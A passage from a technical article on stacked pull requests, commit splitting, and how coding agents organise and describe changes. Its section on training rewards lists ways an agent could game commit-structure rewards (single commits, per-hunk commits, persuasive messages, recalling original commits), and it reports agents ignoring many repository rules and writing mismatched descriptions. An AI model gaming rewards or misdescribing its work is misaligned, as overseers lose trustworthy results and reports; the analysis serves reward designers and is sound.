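      └── timeout-fix       pull request 2: h1, h2, h3
           └── new-version  pull request 3: h6
```

According to GitHub's *About stacked pull requests*, the bottom pull request targets the main branch (or another long-lived branch, such as a release branch), and each of the others targets the branch below it. A pull request's diff compares its branch with its target, so if the timeout fix targeted the main branch, its diff would also contain the rename. Since it targets `rename-helper`, the reviewer sees only h1, h2 and h3, in code where the helper already has its new name. A colleague can review the rename at the same time. Both reviewers also see a map of the stack with the status of every pull request.

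Suppose the reviewer of the rename thinks `check_reply` is too vague and asks for `validate_reply`. The programmer adds a commit to `rename-helper` that changes the name again. The other two branches still contain the earlier version of the rename, so the programmer has to replay h1, h2 and h3 on top of the revised `rename-helper`, and then replay h6 on top of the revised `timeout-fix`. This process, called a cascading rebase, creates new commits, so the programmer also has to force-push, which replaces the branches on the server instead of adding to them.

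Git can replay h1 without a conflict, because the revision changed different lines. But the fix still calls `check_reply`, which no longer exists, so the programmer has to correct that call too. One comment about a name has led to edits in two pull requests and new test runs on all three.

Replaying the changes by hand is tedious. InfoQ's *GitHub Targets Large Merge Problem with Stacked PRs* quotes the programming writer Alan West, who describes five steps that a developer must repeat whenever a reviewer asks for a change near the bottom of the stack. GitHub's command-line extension, `gh stack`, and a "Rebase stack" button on its website now do most of this, but a person still has to resolve real conflicts. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting stacked pull requests*, the extension stops at a conflict, lists the affected files, and continues with the remaining branches once the programmer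 has resolved the conflict.

Stacking can increase the number of test runs. *Stacked PRs* (Schmitt, 2026) describes a four-layer stack that adds a limit on how often people can call a web service. When the developer revises the bottom layer and rebases the rest, the tests run again on all four. If every layer needs one revision, each made at a different time, the tests run 10 extra times (4 + 3 + 2 + 1), compared with four for independent pull requests. The developer can save runs by collecting comments on several layers and pushing the corrections together. Schmitt, who works for the CI company CircleCI, recommends skipping jobs for parts of the project that a layer doesn't touch, but concedes that some repetition is necessary because a change at the bottom can break the code above.

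### Merging from the bottom up

The timeout fix can't merge first, because the main branch has no function called `validate_reply` until the rename merges. GitHub enforces this order. If someone merges pull request 2, GitHub merges 1 and 2 together, leaves 3 open, and rebases 3 so that it targets the main branch. Every pull request at or below the chosen one needs its approvals and passing tests, so a slow review of the rename can hold up a fix that someone approved days ago. Closing a pull request in the middle of the stack without merging it blocks every pull request above it.

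GitHub's *FAQ* describes merging several layers as "a single atomic operation", which would normally mean that either all of them merge or none do. But according to the same page, if a merge fails partway, the lower pull requests stay merged and the others stay open. In the example, the main branch could end up with the rename but without the timeout fix. This is harmless if the program works after every layer, which is another reason to keep the history runnable.

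Squash merging can also cause a conflict when nobody made conflicting changes. After the revision, `rename-helper` has commit A, which changes `do_reply` to `check_reply`, and commit B, which changes `check_reply` to `validate_reply`. Squash merging puts a single new commit, S, on the main branch, which changes `do_reply` directly to `validate_reply`. The `timeout-fix` branch still begins with A and B. In an ordinary rebase, Git tries to replay A on the main branch, looks for the line with `do_reply`, finds `validate_reply` instead, and reports a conflict.

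The programmer can avoid this by telling Git where the branch's own work begins:

```
git rebase --onto S B timeout-fix
```

Git then takes only the commits that come after B on `timeout-fix` and replays them on S. According to GitHub's FAQ, its server and command-line extension now do this automatically. InfoQ recounts earlier advice from 2021 to use only ordinary merges for the lower pull requests in a chain, because squashing and rebasing replace commits that the upper branches still contain.

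### Several commits in one pull request

A programmer could also put the three commits in one pull request and ask the reviewer to read them one at a time. The diffs would be the same, but the two arrangements differ in other ways:

| | Three commits, one pull request | Three stacked pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | One for everything | One for each layer |
| Automatic tests | Usually on the final version only | On every layer |
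| Merging | All at once | All at once, or some layers first |
| After squash merging | One commit | Three commits |
| After a revision at the bottom | Update one branch | Update three branches |

For a patch with six hunks, one pull request is probably enough. One person can review it in a few minutes, and merging the rename a day early gains little. A stack is more useful when the layers need different reviewers, or when the bottom layer is ready long before the top. It also suits teams that always squash each pull request, since each layer keeps its own commit.

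### From emailed patches to GitHub

Kernel developers were reviewing dependent changes separately before any of these tools existed. They send a patch series, with one patch per email. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the subject line gives each patch's place in the series, as in `[PATCH 2/3]`. A long series usually begins with an introduction numbered zero, and the later patches are replies to the first email so that mail programs group them. The introduction doesn't become part of the project's history, so each patch needs a complete description. Under the same guidelines, authors should mention any other patch that theirs depends on and send no more than 15 patches at once to the main mailing lists.

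Gerrit, a web-based review tool developed at Google, made the links between changes automatic. Its unit of review is a single commit, which Gerrit calls a change. Each change has a permanent identifier, under which the author uploads corrections as new versions. If a commit's parent is another change still under review, Gerrit links the two. Gerrit calls a stack of linked changes a relation chain.

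Meta's programmers had a similar system in Phabricator, where people called the practice "stacked diffs". Evan Priestley, one of its creators, built the tool largely because he spent much of his time waiting for reviews, according to InfoQ. Meta's ghstack later let programmers submit stacked diffs to GitHub, and Meta's version control system, Sapling, also manages stacks.

Former Meta engineers founded Graphite in 2020 and built a business on a review website and a merge queue for stacks on GitHub. A merge queue takes approved pull requests in order and tests each with the changes ahead of it before merging. In December 2025, *Building the future of software development with Cursor* (Lutsky, 2025) announced that the maker of the coding tool Cursor would buy Graphite, and said Graphite had hundreds of thousands of engineers as users. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, according to AI Engineer's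 *AI-powered entomology*. In December 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reported the change of name.

GitHub released its own version as a private preview, with a waiting list, on 13 April 2026. Two weeks later, jjpr's *GitHub native pull request stacks*, a guide by the developer of another stacking tool, noted that the extension's merge command didn't work yet and that other tools had no documented way to connect to it. A public preview followed on 30 July. Stacks have been generally available on every github.com plan since 6 October, according to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests generally available* (2026). The version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers doesn't have them yet.

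### What GitHub's stacks can't do

All the branches in a stack have to be in the same repository. This excludes most outside contributors to open-source projects, who usually can't create branches in the project's repository. They work in a fork instead, which is a copy under their own account. They can still put several commits in one pull request, or wait for each pull request to merge before opening the next. Kernel contributors don't have this problem, since anyone can email a patch series.

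Merge queues work with stacks, but if one pull request drops out of the queue, for example because its tests fail, GitHub also removes all those above it. According to the October announcement, a stack goes through the queue in a single group. However, GitHub's troubleshooting page still describes an exception for big stacks. A group can exceed its maximum size by up to 50%, and any remaining pull requests go into the next group. With a limit of ten, a stack of up to 15 could stay together.

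Trunk (2026), a company with a competing merge queue, tests a whole stack as one block, which saves money by reducing the number of test runs. But a test of the combined result can't reveal that a middle layer fails without the one above it. To catch that, the team would have to rely on earlier tests of each pull request.

Rebasing can also remove a pull request's approvals. Some projects cancel an approval when the code changes afterwards, so that nobody can add unreviewed edits. Since October, GitHub has kept approvals when someone uses its button to rebase an otherwise unchanged stack onto a newer main branch. In the example, though, the author changed the bottom layer and then the call in the fix, so the fix's reviewer may have to approve it again.

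Teams with their own merging scripts may have to rewrite them, because GitHub supports stacks only in its asynchronous merge API. GitHub is also still introducing automatic merging for stacks. According to the July documentation, stacks didn't support it, and in October GitHub announced that it would arrive over the following weeks.

### What happened to 29,580 chains

The largest study of stacking is *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 401,256 Gerrit changes and 29,580 chains from 15 projects, five each from OpenStack, which makes cloud computing software, Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and ONAP, which automates telephone and data networks. It compares changes in chains with single changes of similar size.

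Wikimedia's server configuration project distorts the totals. It accounts for 118,257 of the changes, including a chain of 59,945 generated by software. The researchers excluded this project from their combined statistics. In the other 14 projects, between 5% and 49% of changes were in a chain, with a median of 17%.

The paper's abstract reports that use increased in 14 of 15 projects, but its table shows increases in ten, decreases in four, and no clear trend in the last. The abstract's figure seems to include every significant trend, whether up or down. One of the ten is the server configuration project. All four decreases were in ONAP, where one project's share of changes in chains fell from over 60% in 2018–2019 to under 20% by 2024. Stacking became more common in OpenStack and Wikimedia and less common in ONAP.

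Most chains are short. The median length was two changes in 12 of the 15 projects, although the longest human-written chain had 98. Long chains tend to come in bursts when someone works through a large cleanup. In December 2018, one author divided a cleanup of OpenStack's web dashboard into 17 chains averaging nine changes each.

The typical time between uploading one change in a chain and the next was 14 minutes, so many developers seem to have finished several changes before submitting any of them, instead of starting the next while they waited for a review. But in many projects, a quarter of the gaps exceeded 18 hours.

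#### Time in review

According to the study's headline result, changes in chains took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size. The measurement ran from the first upload to the final decision and included changes that the authors or maintainers abandoned, so "to merge" isn't quite accurate. The ratio also varied a great deal between projects and sizes:

| Changes | Median hours, in a chain | Median hours, single |
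|---|---|---|
| OpenStack, 30–99 lines | 324 | 180 |
| ONAP, 30–99 lines | 25 | 25 |
| Wikimedia, up to 9 lines | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Wikimedia, 10–29 lines | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Wikimedia, 30–99 lines | 20 | 11 |
| Wikimedia, 100–999 lines | 66 | 4.4 |
| Wikimedia, 1,000 lines or more | 59 | 0.4 |

Chains were clearly slower in OpenStack, made no difference to medium-sized changes in ONAP, and were faster for small changes in Wikimedia. The small Wikimedia changes may include automatic changes from the server configuration project. Another table, which excludes that project, has medians of 32 to 44 hours for Wikimedia's chains, which are hard to reconcile with 0.2 and 2.2.

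The huge gap in the last row is also suspect because half of Wikimedia's single changes of 1,000 lines or more were finished within 25 minutes, too fast for anyone to have read them carefully. Many were probably routine or automatic updates. If so, the gap reflects the kind of work people put in chains more than delays from chaining.

Belhouchette and colleagues acknowledge that the study is observational and can't separate the effect of a chain from the difficulty of the task. People may use chains for harder tasks. Part of the delay is built into the method, because a change that has to wait for the one below it takes longer even if its own review is quick.

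The comparison also doesn't match the choice a programmer faces. Someone with 300 lines of work can submit them as one change or as a chain of three 100-line changes, but the study compares each change in the chain with an unrelated single change of 100 lines. To find out whether stacking delays the work, researchers would have to compare the time until the last layer merges with the time an equivalent large change takes to merge.

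#### Tests, comments and the middle of the chain

The study found that changes in chains had many more CI jobs than single changes in OpenStack. Its table gives medians of 10 jobs at the bottom of a chain, 14 in the middle and 11 at the top. The researchers report the medians as 10 to 23, but the 23 is an average. Their median of fewer than two jobs for single changes looks wrong, because OpenStack tests changes before merging them, yet the median single change had zero CI jobs in every size group. The study counted messages from known CI accounts and may have missed some.

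The difference in averages is smaller. Among OpenStack changes of 100 to 999 lines, those in chains averaged 30 jobs and single changes averaged 12. Chains should increase testing for the reasons in Schmitt's example, so the direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain. In ONAP, which tests less strictly, the medians for chains were no higher than those for single changes.

The text and the tables are also inconsistent about comments. According to the text, changes in OpenStack's chains received more inline comments (those attached to particular lines) than single changes of every size. In the table, chains have lower medians in all five size groups, such as 4 against 15 for changes of 30 to 99 lines. The labels for inline comments and general discussion may have been swapped somewhere, because the inline numbers in one table resemble the general discussion numbers in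 another. The claim would still be wrong after a swap, since the medians for general discussion were also lower for chains in every group except the largest. According to the tables, OpenStack reviewers mostly commented less on each change in a chain than on a single change of similar size.

Changes in the middle of a chain waited longest. In OpenStack, the median was about 15 days in the middle, 11 at the bottom and 13.5 at the top, and the middle was also slowest in the other two groups of projects. A middle change has to wait for the ones below it while its author keeps adapting it to their revisions. But it needed no more versions than the bottom change, with a median of three for both in OpenStack, although the middle had more according to the text. Only chains of at least three changes have a middle, so some of the extra waiting could be because the work was longer and perhaps harder.

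The researchers also found that 33.5% of the changes in chains had a different parent by the end of review, most often because the author had detached them from another change under review. The share was 25% in OpenStack and 50% in ONAP. In one ONAP review, the parent had been abandoned, and the reviewer told the author that the change couldn't merge until it was rebased. A programmer who stacks five changes on a design that the maintainers then reject may have to redo all five.

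When the bottom change in a chain took longer to review, the changes above it tended to take longer too. The rank correlation between the bottom change's review time and the average for those above it was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both rank the chains in the same order. Belhouchette and colleagues suggest giving the bottom change extra attention early on, which makes sense because a late correction there affects all the others. But the correlation doesn't prove that this would help, since a difficult task could produce difficult changes at every level.

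### Vendors' numbers and practitioners' advice

Companies that sell stacking tools report that stacking makes teams faster. In its October announcement, GitHub claims that repositories using stacks merged 9% more code than their peers after the public preview began. It also claims that over two thirds of the "top 1%" of repositories now use stacks and that their time to merge has improved by 5%. GitHub doesn't say how it ranked the repositories, how it chose the peers, or whether the teams that adopted stacks were already speeding up. More merged code isn't necessarily an improvement, especially when agents write much of it.

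These claims don't directly contradict the Gerrit study. A team could merge more code overall while each change waits longer, because its programmers keep working in the meantime. Nobody seems to have tested this with a controlled comparison.

InfoQ also repeats a claim from the April launch that, among 1.5 million pull requests, those of 200 to 400 lines had 40% fewer defects than larger ones and were approved three times as fast. This claim is about size, so it would apply equally to small pull requests that aren't in a stack, and it has the same weaknesses as other advice on review limits. The customer testimonials are even weaker evidence. TED's chief technology officer calls reviews of stacked changes faster and more accurate, but gives no measurements.

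West advises stopping at three or four pull requests, because beyond that, keeping track of the dependencies is more trouble than the easier reviews are worth. This is one practitioner's rule of thumb, but Gerrit's users mostly stay within it. In 11 of the 15 projects, at least three quarters of the chains had four changes or fewer. The kernel's limit of 15 patches is much higher, but kernel developers can send a series as a set of emails without managing a separate branch for each patch.

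### Whether dependent changes need separate reviews

Independent changes should have separate pull requests. Putting the version number, a spelling correction and an unrelated bug fix in a stack only makes them wait for each other. This is a particular risk with coding agents, which can easily stack each task on the last even when the two are unrelated. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, made the same point when GitHub launched its preview, but went further and objected to stacking altogether, saying there is no point in reviewing dependent changes separately.

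The second half of the objection is too strong. A reviewer can check that the rename reached every caller without knowing anything about timeouts, and the fix is easier to read without the rename mixed in. But the objection does apply to some changes. If the bottom layer adds a function that nothing calls until the third layer, its reviewer has to guess whether the function does what the later code needs, or open the third layer to find out. Having to open the third layer takes away some of the benefit of splitting the work.

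GitHub's advice makes this problem more likely. GitHub suggests putting database changes in a low layer, the code that uses them in the next, and the user interface on top, and starting a new branch when moving from core logic to tests. Schmitt's example likewise leaves the integration tests for the last pull request. Following GitHub's advice would put h3 in a different review from the fix it tests, contrary to Google's rule. It would also leave the first layers of a feature unused until the last layer turns the feature on, which the kernel's maintainers discourage because bisection then identifies the wrong patch as the source of a bug. For a large feature, the author can often avoid both problems by making each layer a small, working part of the feature, with its own database change, code and tests.

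## Getting coding agents to deliver small commits

A coding agent can produce a stack by choosing the layers before writing any code and building them from the bottom up, or by finishing the whole change and then dividing it. GitHub now recommends the first approach in its instructions for agents, while most untangling research deals with finished patches. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches by giving agents the same tasks, so the arguments for each are based on reasoning about how it works.

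### Planning first or splitting afterwards

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the timeout bug in the example program. An agent that plans first reads the code, notices the badly named helper, and plans separate layers for the rename, the fix and the version number. It commits the rename and runs the tests before starting on the fix, so it has tested the version with only the rename. If the fix later changes a line that the rename also changed, the two edits are already in separate commits. The user can also review the bottom layer before the agent builds on it, when a wrong design is easiest to correct.

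The weakness of planning the layers in advance is that the agent chooses the boundaries when it knows least about the code. It might be halfway through a fix before it notices that a helper function has a bad name. The rename belongs in a new layer below the fix, but GitHub's extension adds new layers only at the top. A person can insert a layer with `gh stack modify`, a full-screen editor described in GitHub's *gh stack*, but an agent can't operate it and has to take the stack apart and rebuild it. Leaving the rename in the fix's layer is easier, but that layer then mixes two changes.

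Committing during the work also records false starts, such as edits the agent later reverses. Lin and colleagues tested agents on finished changes because a messy history may reflect a misunderstanding with the user rather than poor organisation. Squash merging removes a false start if all of it is in one layer. Some agents also commit before they have changed anything. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) started from 21,513 agent commits. These seem to have included 3,149 planning commits, most of which changed no files.

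An agent that splits a finished patch avoids this clutter, because the final diff contains only the changes that were kept. This also works for a session in which the user kept adding requests, which nobody could have planned. But the intermediate versions never existed, so a tool such as RucTangle has to construct and check them. A reviewer also sees nothing until the end, when a mistake in code that later changes depend on takes the most work to correct.

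Agents are still mediocre at splitting changes, judging by their moderate agreement with developers in AtomicCommitBench, but they received only the finished diff and the old code. An agent splitting its own work could also use its session log, which often records why it made each edit, so the scores may understate what it could do. It could also write a plan first and then tidy up its commits at the end. Even a partly wrong plan would give it a list of purposes to sort the hunks into.

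### GitHub's instructions for agents

A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. GitHub publishes one for stacks, and Vercel's *gh stack* is a copy of it in the repository of the web framework Next.js. During the private preview, GitHub advertised the skill both for breaking up a large diff and for working in stacks from the start. A later version, GitHub's *gh-stack*, tells agents to create the stack before writing files, rather than build everything on the main branch and split it afterwards.

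Version 0.0.5 of the skill has ten rules for agents. Seven are about operating the commands. For example, the agent must always supply a branch name, because a command that stops to ask for one will wait forever. GitHub devotes the other three to what goes where:

- Plan the layers by dependency before writing code. Foundations such as data models go at the bottom, and any code that uses them goes in the same layer or a higher one.
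- Choose deliberately which edits go into each commit, instead of committing everything at once.
- If a lower layer needs a change, go down to it, make the change there, and replay the layers above.

Suppose an agent is working on the version number when a reviewer asks for a better name than `check_reply`. Under the last rule, it would do roughly this:

```
gh stack checkout rename-helper
# edit the files
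git commit -am "Use a clearer name for the helper"
gh stack rebase --upstack
gh stack top
```

The `rebase` command updates the two layers above, and `gh stack top` returns to the version layer. GitHub's *Typical Workflows* and *Managing stacked pull requests* warn against working around the problem in the current layer. If the agent fixed the problem in the version layer, the rename's reviewer would never see the fix, and the version's reviewer would get an unrelated edit.

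To follow the rule, the agent must know which layer a change belongs to. When this is unclear, GitHub suggests looking up which commits have touched the file. That works if each layer has its own files, but in the six-hunk patch both the rename and the fix change `client.py`. Such overlaps are common, as at least one file had hunks from different commits in 35.4% of the episodes that Lin and colleagues took from real projects. The skill's examples of choosing edits also add whole files, which would not separate h1 from h4.

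The skill repeats GitHub's advice to start a new layer for tests, but in GitHub's longest example the agent commits the tests for some login code in the same layer as the code, which is the better arrangement. GitHub also tells agents to start a separate stack for unrelated work, although a trivial fix, such as correcting a typo, may stay in the current stack.

Graphite has its own skill. Its quick reference is a list of commands, and Graphite leaves the choice of layers out of it.

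### A 1,721-line pull request in four layers

GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* describes an agent that adds product search to a shopping assistant. The assistant is a chat window that has been giving made-up answers. The agent delivers a single pull request with 1,721 changed lines and an unhelpful description, and the reviewer puts it off. GitHub then shows the same feature as a stack:

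| Layer, from the bottom | Contents | Who writes it | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A product catalogue with sample entries and code to read it | A data agent | Data types, validation and safe queries |
| API | An address to which other parts of the program send searches | A backend agent | Bad input, errors and a stable reply format |
| Wiring | The chat sends searches and answers from real products | A frontend agent | Whether each answer comes from a real reply, and what happens if the search fails |
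| Interface | Product cards with links to their sources | The same frontend agent | Whether the links work, and how loading, empty results and errors look |

Each agent starts from the finished layer below and commits when the automatic checks pass. GitHub separates the wiring from the interface, even though they have the same author, so that the interface's reviewer doesn't also have to check the data flow. GitHub recommends reading the stack from the top to learn the goal, then reviewing it from the bottom.

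In the example, an automatic reviewer finds two problems in the data layer, and a person agrees that they need fixing. The data agent corrects them, and the other three layers then have to be rebased onto the new version. GitHub warns that the rebase button on its website creates commits without a cryptographic signature. This can block the merge if the project requires signed commits. Running the rebase from the command line avoids the problem.

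The example illustrates the approach but doesn't test it, because GitHub doesn't report the size of each layer or how long any review took. Four equal layers would have about 430 lines each, far fewer than 1,721 but still slightly above Smart Bear's recommended maximum.

Some programmers set stricter limits. According to InfoQ, Joe Buza prompts agents to keep each pull request under 200 lines and to make each layer "do one logical thing and make sense on its own". Alan West limits each stack to three or four pull requests. A feature of 1,721 lines can't meet both limits in one stack, because it would need at least nine pull requests of under 200 lines. The team would have to relax one of the limits or deliver the feature as several stacks, one after another.

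An agent can also satisfy the 200-line limit by splitting a change wherever it reaches 200 lines. Buza's other condition, that a change contain one logical thing, is meant to prevent this, but a program can check that much less easily than it can count lines. The median agent commit that Voria and colleagues analysed already changed only one file, but a commit that small may still contain only half of a rename.

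### Where to cut

The extension creates the branches, replays them after a change, points each pull request at the one below, and lets the agent move between layers. Someone still has to decide where one layer ends and the next begins. GitHub's tutorial *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* tells Copilot users that "you own the shape of the stack", even if the agent helped to plan it.

The tutorial recommends asking the agent to propose layers, then asking it to flag any that are too large or depend on a layer above. The user has the agent build only the bottom layer and reviews it before continuing, because a mistake there spreads to everything built on it. A layer that seems to need a long description is probably too big. These are sensible habits, but the tutorial's own plan for adding user accounts to an application shows how easily a reasonable-looking division can go wrong:

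1. The data model for users.
2. Endpoints that create, read, update and delete records.
3. Code that checks whether a request comes from a logged-in user.
4. All the tests.

The layers are in a valid dependency order, but GitHub also suggests merging each layer as soon as it is approved and passes its checks. A team that used this order and merged early could have endpoints for editing accounts on its main branch before the login check that restricts access to them, and no new tests for either. Putting the login check below the endpoints would also be valid, and much safer. The extension would accept either order, because it doesn't check how the program behaves when only some of the layers are merged.

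Rebasing branches is a minor problem by comparison. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that agents take over rebases and conflict resolution, but conflicts explained only one of the 92 rejections of agents' pull requests in their sample.

### Rules in repository files

Many projects write standing instructions for agents in a file named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of these files in 26.3% of the 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories it checked in October 2026.

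OpenAI requires its agent Codex to follow such files. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from OpenAI. Under this prompt, Codex must obey any `AGENTS.md` in the same folder as a file it changes, or in a folder above. If two of these files conflict, the one nearer to the changed file takes precedence, and a direct request from the user overrides both. A project can therefore require small pull requests, but a user can override that requirement by asking for all the changes at once.

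Most of the commit rules Zarzycki counted are about describing a change rather than dividing it. Among files with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require a structured first line such as Conventional Commits, which starts the message with a label like `fix:` or `refactor:`. Among files with rules on pull request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or other evidence of checking. Zarzycki has no comparable count for rules on the size or purpose of a commit. The labels may indirectly encourage agents to split changes, because neither `fix:` nor `refactor:` accurately describes a commit that does both.

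*Agent READMEs* (2025) classified 12.62% of the instructions in Codex's files as relating to development process, a slightly larger share than for Copilot or Claude Code. The practitioner's guide *Stacked PRs Meet Coding Agents* proposes a short `AGENTS.md` with instructions to use `gh stack` for multi-step features and to put one logical unit of work in each pull request.

According to Zarzycki, 74.0% of the instructions in these files come without a reason. It is unknown whether reasons make agents more likely to comply, but they might help agents handle cases that a rule doesn't cover. An agent told to separate refactoring "so that we can revert a fix without losing the cleanup" has some basis for deciding what to do with the helper's name.

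### Whether agents follow the rules

Voria and colleagues had language models extract instructions from repository files and write a small program to check each one. They then ran the programs on commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They could check 2,053 instructions, and agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none.

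Small samples explain part of this split. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and 26.3% had only one, so those with one could only score 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. Checking that an agent follows a few of a project's rules therefore gives little assurance that it follows the rest.

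Rules on the development process, such as commit formats and branching, averaged 34.0%, the lowest of any category with a reasonable number of instructions. This is weak evidence that agents neglect such rules in particular, because there were only 50 of them and the differences from other categories were no longer significant when the comparison was limited to instructions with at least three relevant commits, which left 14 process rules.

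The checking programs were also unreliable. The researchers inspected 94 and found that 27 did not test what the instruction required. Some treated an example in the file as a literal requirement, which understated compliance. Many of the programs overstated it by reporting compliance whenever they found nothing to check. The researchers did not compare the results with those of agents that lacked the instruction, so some of the compliance may be what the agents would have done anyway.

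The study doesn't show whether agents follow a rule to give each commit one purpose. Each program checked one commit at a time, so it could verify a message's format but couldn't detect that the next commit contained the other half of a rename.

Other research suggests that instructions are more likely to work if they name a specific tool. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used tools much more often when a file in the repository named them. Naming `gh stack` may therefore be enough to make an agent create stacks, though not necessarily good ones. In the same study, agents completed slightly more tasks with files written by developers and slightly fewer with files written by language models, and costs rose by about 20%. Zarzycki cites a preprint by Zhang and colleagues in which random rules helped agents as much as carefully chosen ones. So if an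 agent does better after a team adds a commit rule, the rule's content may not be the reason.

No one seems to have published data on whether maintainers accept agents' pull requests more often, or review them faster, when the agent is told to stack them. GitHub claims that repositories with stacks merged 9% more code, but that figure covers whole repositories rather than agents' pull requests alone. A direct test would give agents the same tasks with and without the skill, and compare the time until the last layer merges, the number of review rounds and the faults found later.

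In the meantime, a team can enforce the mechanical rules with software. Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest moving workflow rules out of instruction files and into CI or hooks (scripts that Git runs at set points, such as before it records a commit). A script can reject a badly formatted commit message or a 900-line pull request, and CI can check that the program loads after each commit. A reviewer still has to judge whether the changes are split in sensible places.

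### What training rewards

Training has probably done little to discourage the large commits that prompts and scripts are meant to prevent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes systems such as SWE-RL and DeepSWE, which researchers trained this way to resolve issues in software projects. A common reward for such tasks depends only on whether the final code passes the tests, so the six-hunk patch earns the same reward whether the agent delivers it as one commit, three, or six.

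No published research seems to have trained a model, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, to divide changes into good commits or make them easier to review, though companies may have done so privately. The detector that Koh and colleagues fine-tuned recognises mixed commits but doesn't split them. The closest work using reinforcement learning trains models to write the text around a pull request. The survey mentions a system that learned to write missing pull request descriptions, with a reward based on ROUGE, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference. *Sphinx* (2026) trains a model to write review comments and rewards it for each checklist item it covers. Longer comments tend to cover more items whether or not they are better, so *Sphinx* lowers the reward for longer comments.

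Training data for splitting would be easy to collect. Lin and colleagues found 2,558 suitable runs of commits in only ten projects. Anyone could squash each run into one commit and train a model to recover the original commits, though the model would also learn the developers' bad habits.

### How an agent could game each measure

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a model may find ways to earn the score without doing what its designers wanted. Every obvious candidate for commit structure has this problem:

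| Possible reward | How an agent could earn it without a good split |
|---|---|
| The patches apply in order | Put everything in one commit |
| The program loads after every commit | Put everything in one commit |
| Each test failure traces back to one commit | Put everything in one commit |
| Every commit is under 200 lines | Cut at arbitrary points |
| More commits | Make one commit per hunk |
| New tests start to pass evenly across the commits | Add a trivial test to each commit |
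| Agreement with the developers' commits (ARI) | Group by file, or recall the original commits from training |
| A language model prefers the history | Write long, persuasive messages |
| A person merges the pull request quickly | Choose trivial changes or careless reviewers |

Jiang and colleagues point out that a single commit can satisfy their requirements for a runnable history, so when they evaluate tools, they also report how many commits each method makes and how the newly passing tests are spread among them. This is enough to compare tools that weren't trained on these measures, but it may not be enough when a model gets thousands of attempts to exploit them in training.

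Rewarding both runnable versions and small commits rules out the most trivial answers but still allows bad splits. For example, the split {h2, h6}, {h1, h3}, {h4, h5}, in that order, has three small commits, and the program runs after each. But the timeout constant is in the same commit as the version number, so reverting the version change will break the timeout fix.

A reward for tracing test failures to one commit would catch this mistake. But that reward and the one for runnable versions both favour fewer commits, while a size limit favours more. The weight the designers give each would determine how finely the agent splits its work.

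ARI is harder to cheat, since putting every change in one commit and giving each hunk its own commit both score 0. Its main drawback is that it penalises reasonable splits that differ from the developer's. Grouping changes by file also scored 0.34 in AtomicCommitBench, so a model that learned this shortcut early in training might be slow to unlearn it.

It would also be safer to freeze the final code before rewarding an agent for how it splits the change into commits. An agent rewarded for the code and the split at the same time could make its patch easier to divide by leaving out a necessary refactoring or a test that touches several parts of the program. The task that Lin and colleagues define rules this out by requiring the commits to add up to exactly the original change.

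A more meaningful reward would measure how useful the history is, for example whether another agent repairs a bug more often when it has the commits. But RucTangle's histories, together with a bisect result, produced only about one extra success in every 20 repair attempts, so a trainer would need many attempts to tell a slightly better split from a lucky one. An easier precaution is to train on some measures and keep another out of the reward. If agreement with developers rises during training while test failures become harder to trace to one commit, the model has probably learned to raise its score rather than to split changes well.

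## Commit messages that explain a change, and messages that mislead

Even in a well-split history, the diffs show only what changed. People and agents who read the history later rely on the commit messages for the reasons, and a wrong reason can be worse than none. Agents now write many of these messages, sometimes for changes another agent made.

### What the diff leaves out

The diff of the timeout commit shows that `connect` now has a time limit. It doesn't show why the program needed one, which other fixes the programmer rejected, or what must keep working if someone changes the limit later. A poor message just repeats the diff:

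```
Fix timeout

Add a timeout argument to connect(), add TIMEOUT_SECONDS to the
config, and add a test.
```

With a few invented details, a better one might be:

```
Stop waiting for a server that does not answer

A user reported that the program hangs forever if the server does
not answer, because connect() had no time limit. Give up after 30
seconds.

Setting the limit in cli.py would leave scripts that import client.py
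without one. A 10-second limit would cut off users on slow connections.

Connections that take less than 30 seconds must still succeed.
```

A programmer who later wants a shorter limit now knows whom it would affect. The message also helps the reviewer. If h2 mistakenly set the constant to 30000, the reviewer could catch the bug by comparing that value with the 30 seconds in the message.

In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) surveyed 64 developers, who said they valued descriptions of a change's purpose and code because these record why it was made. But when the researchers analysed 80,000 pull requests, the best predictor of acceptance was whether the submitter had stated what kind of feedback they wanted.

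### What agents write

Three studies of how AI coding agents explain their changes use AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests that ends in August 2025. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) uses an automatic classifier to find commit messages that describe both what changed and why. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) looks for descriptions that don't match the code. The merge rates and times below come from *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026).

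| Agent | Messages with both what and why | Descriptions that clearly don't match | Pull requests merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68% | 0.9% | 59% | 2 hours |
| Cursor | 63% | 4.5% | 65% | 54 minutes |
| Devin | 57% | 0.4% | 54% | 9 hours |
| Copilot | 41% | 8.7% | 43% | 13 hours |
| Codex | 32% | 0.8% | 83% | About 1 minute |

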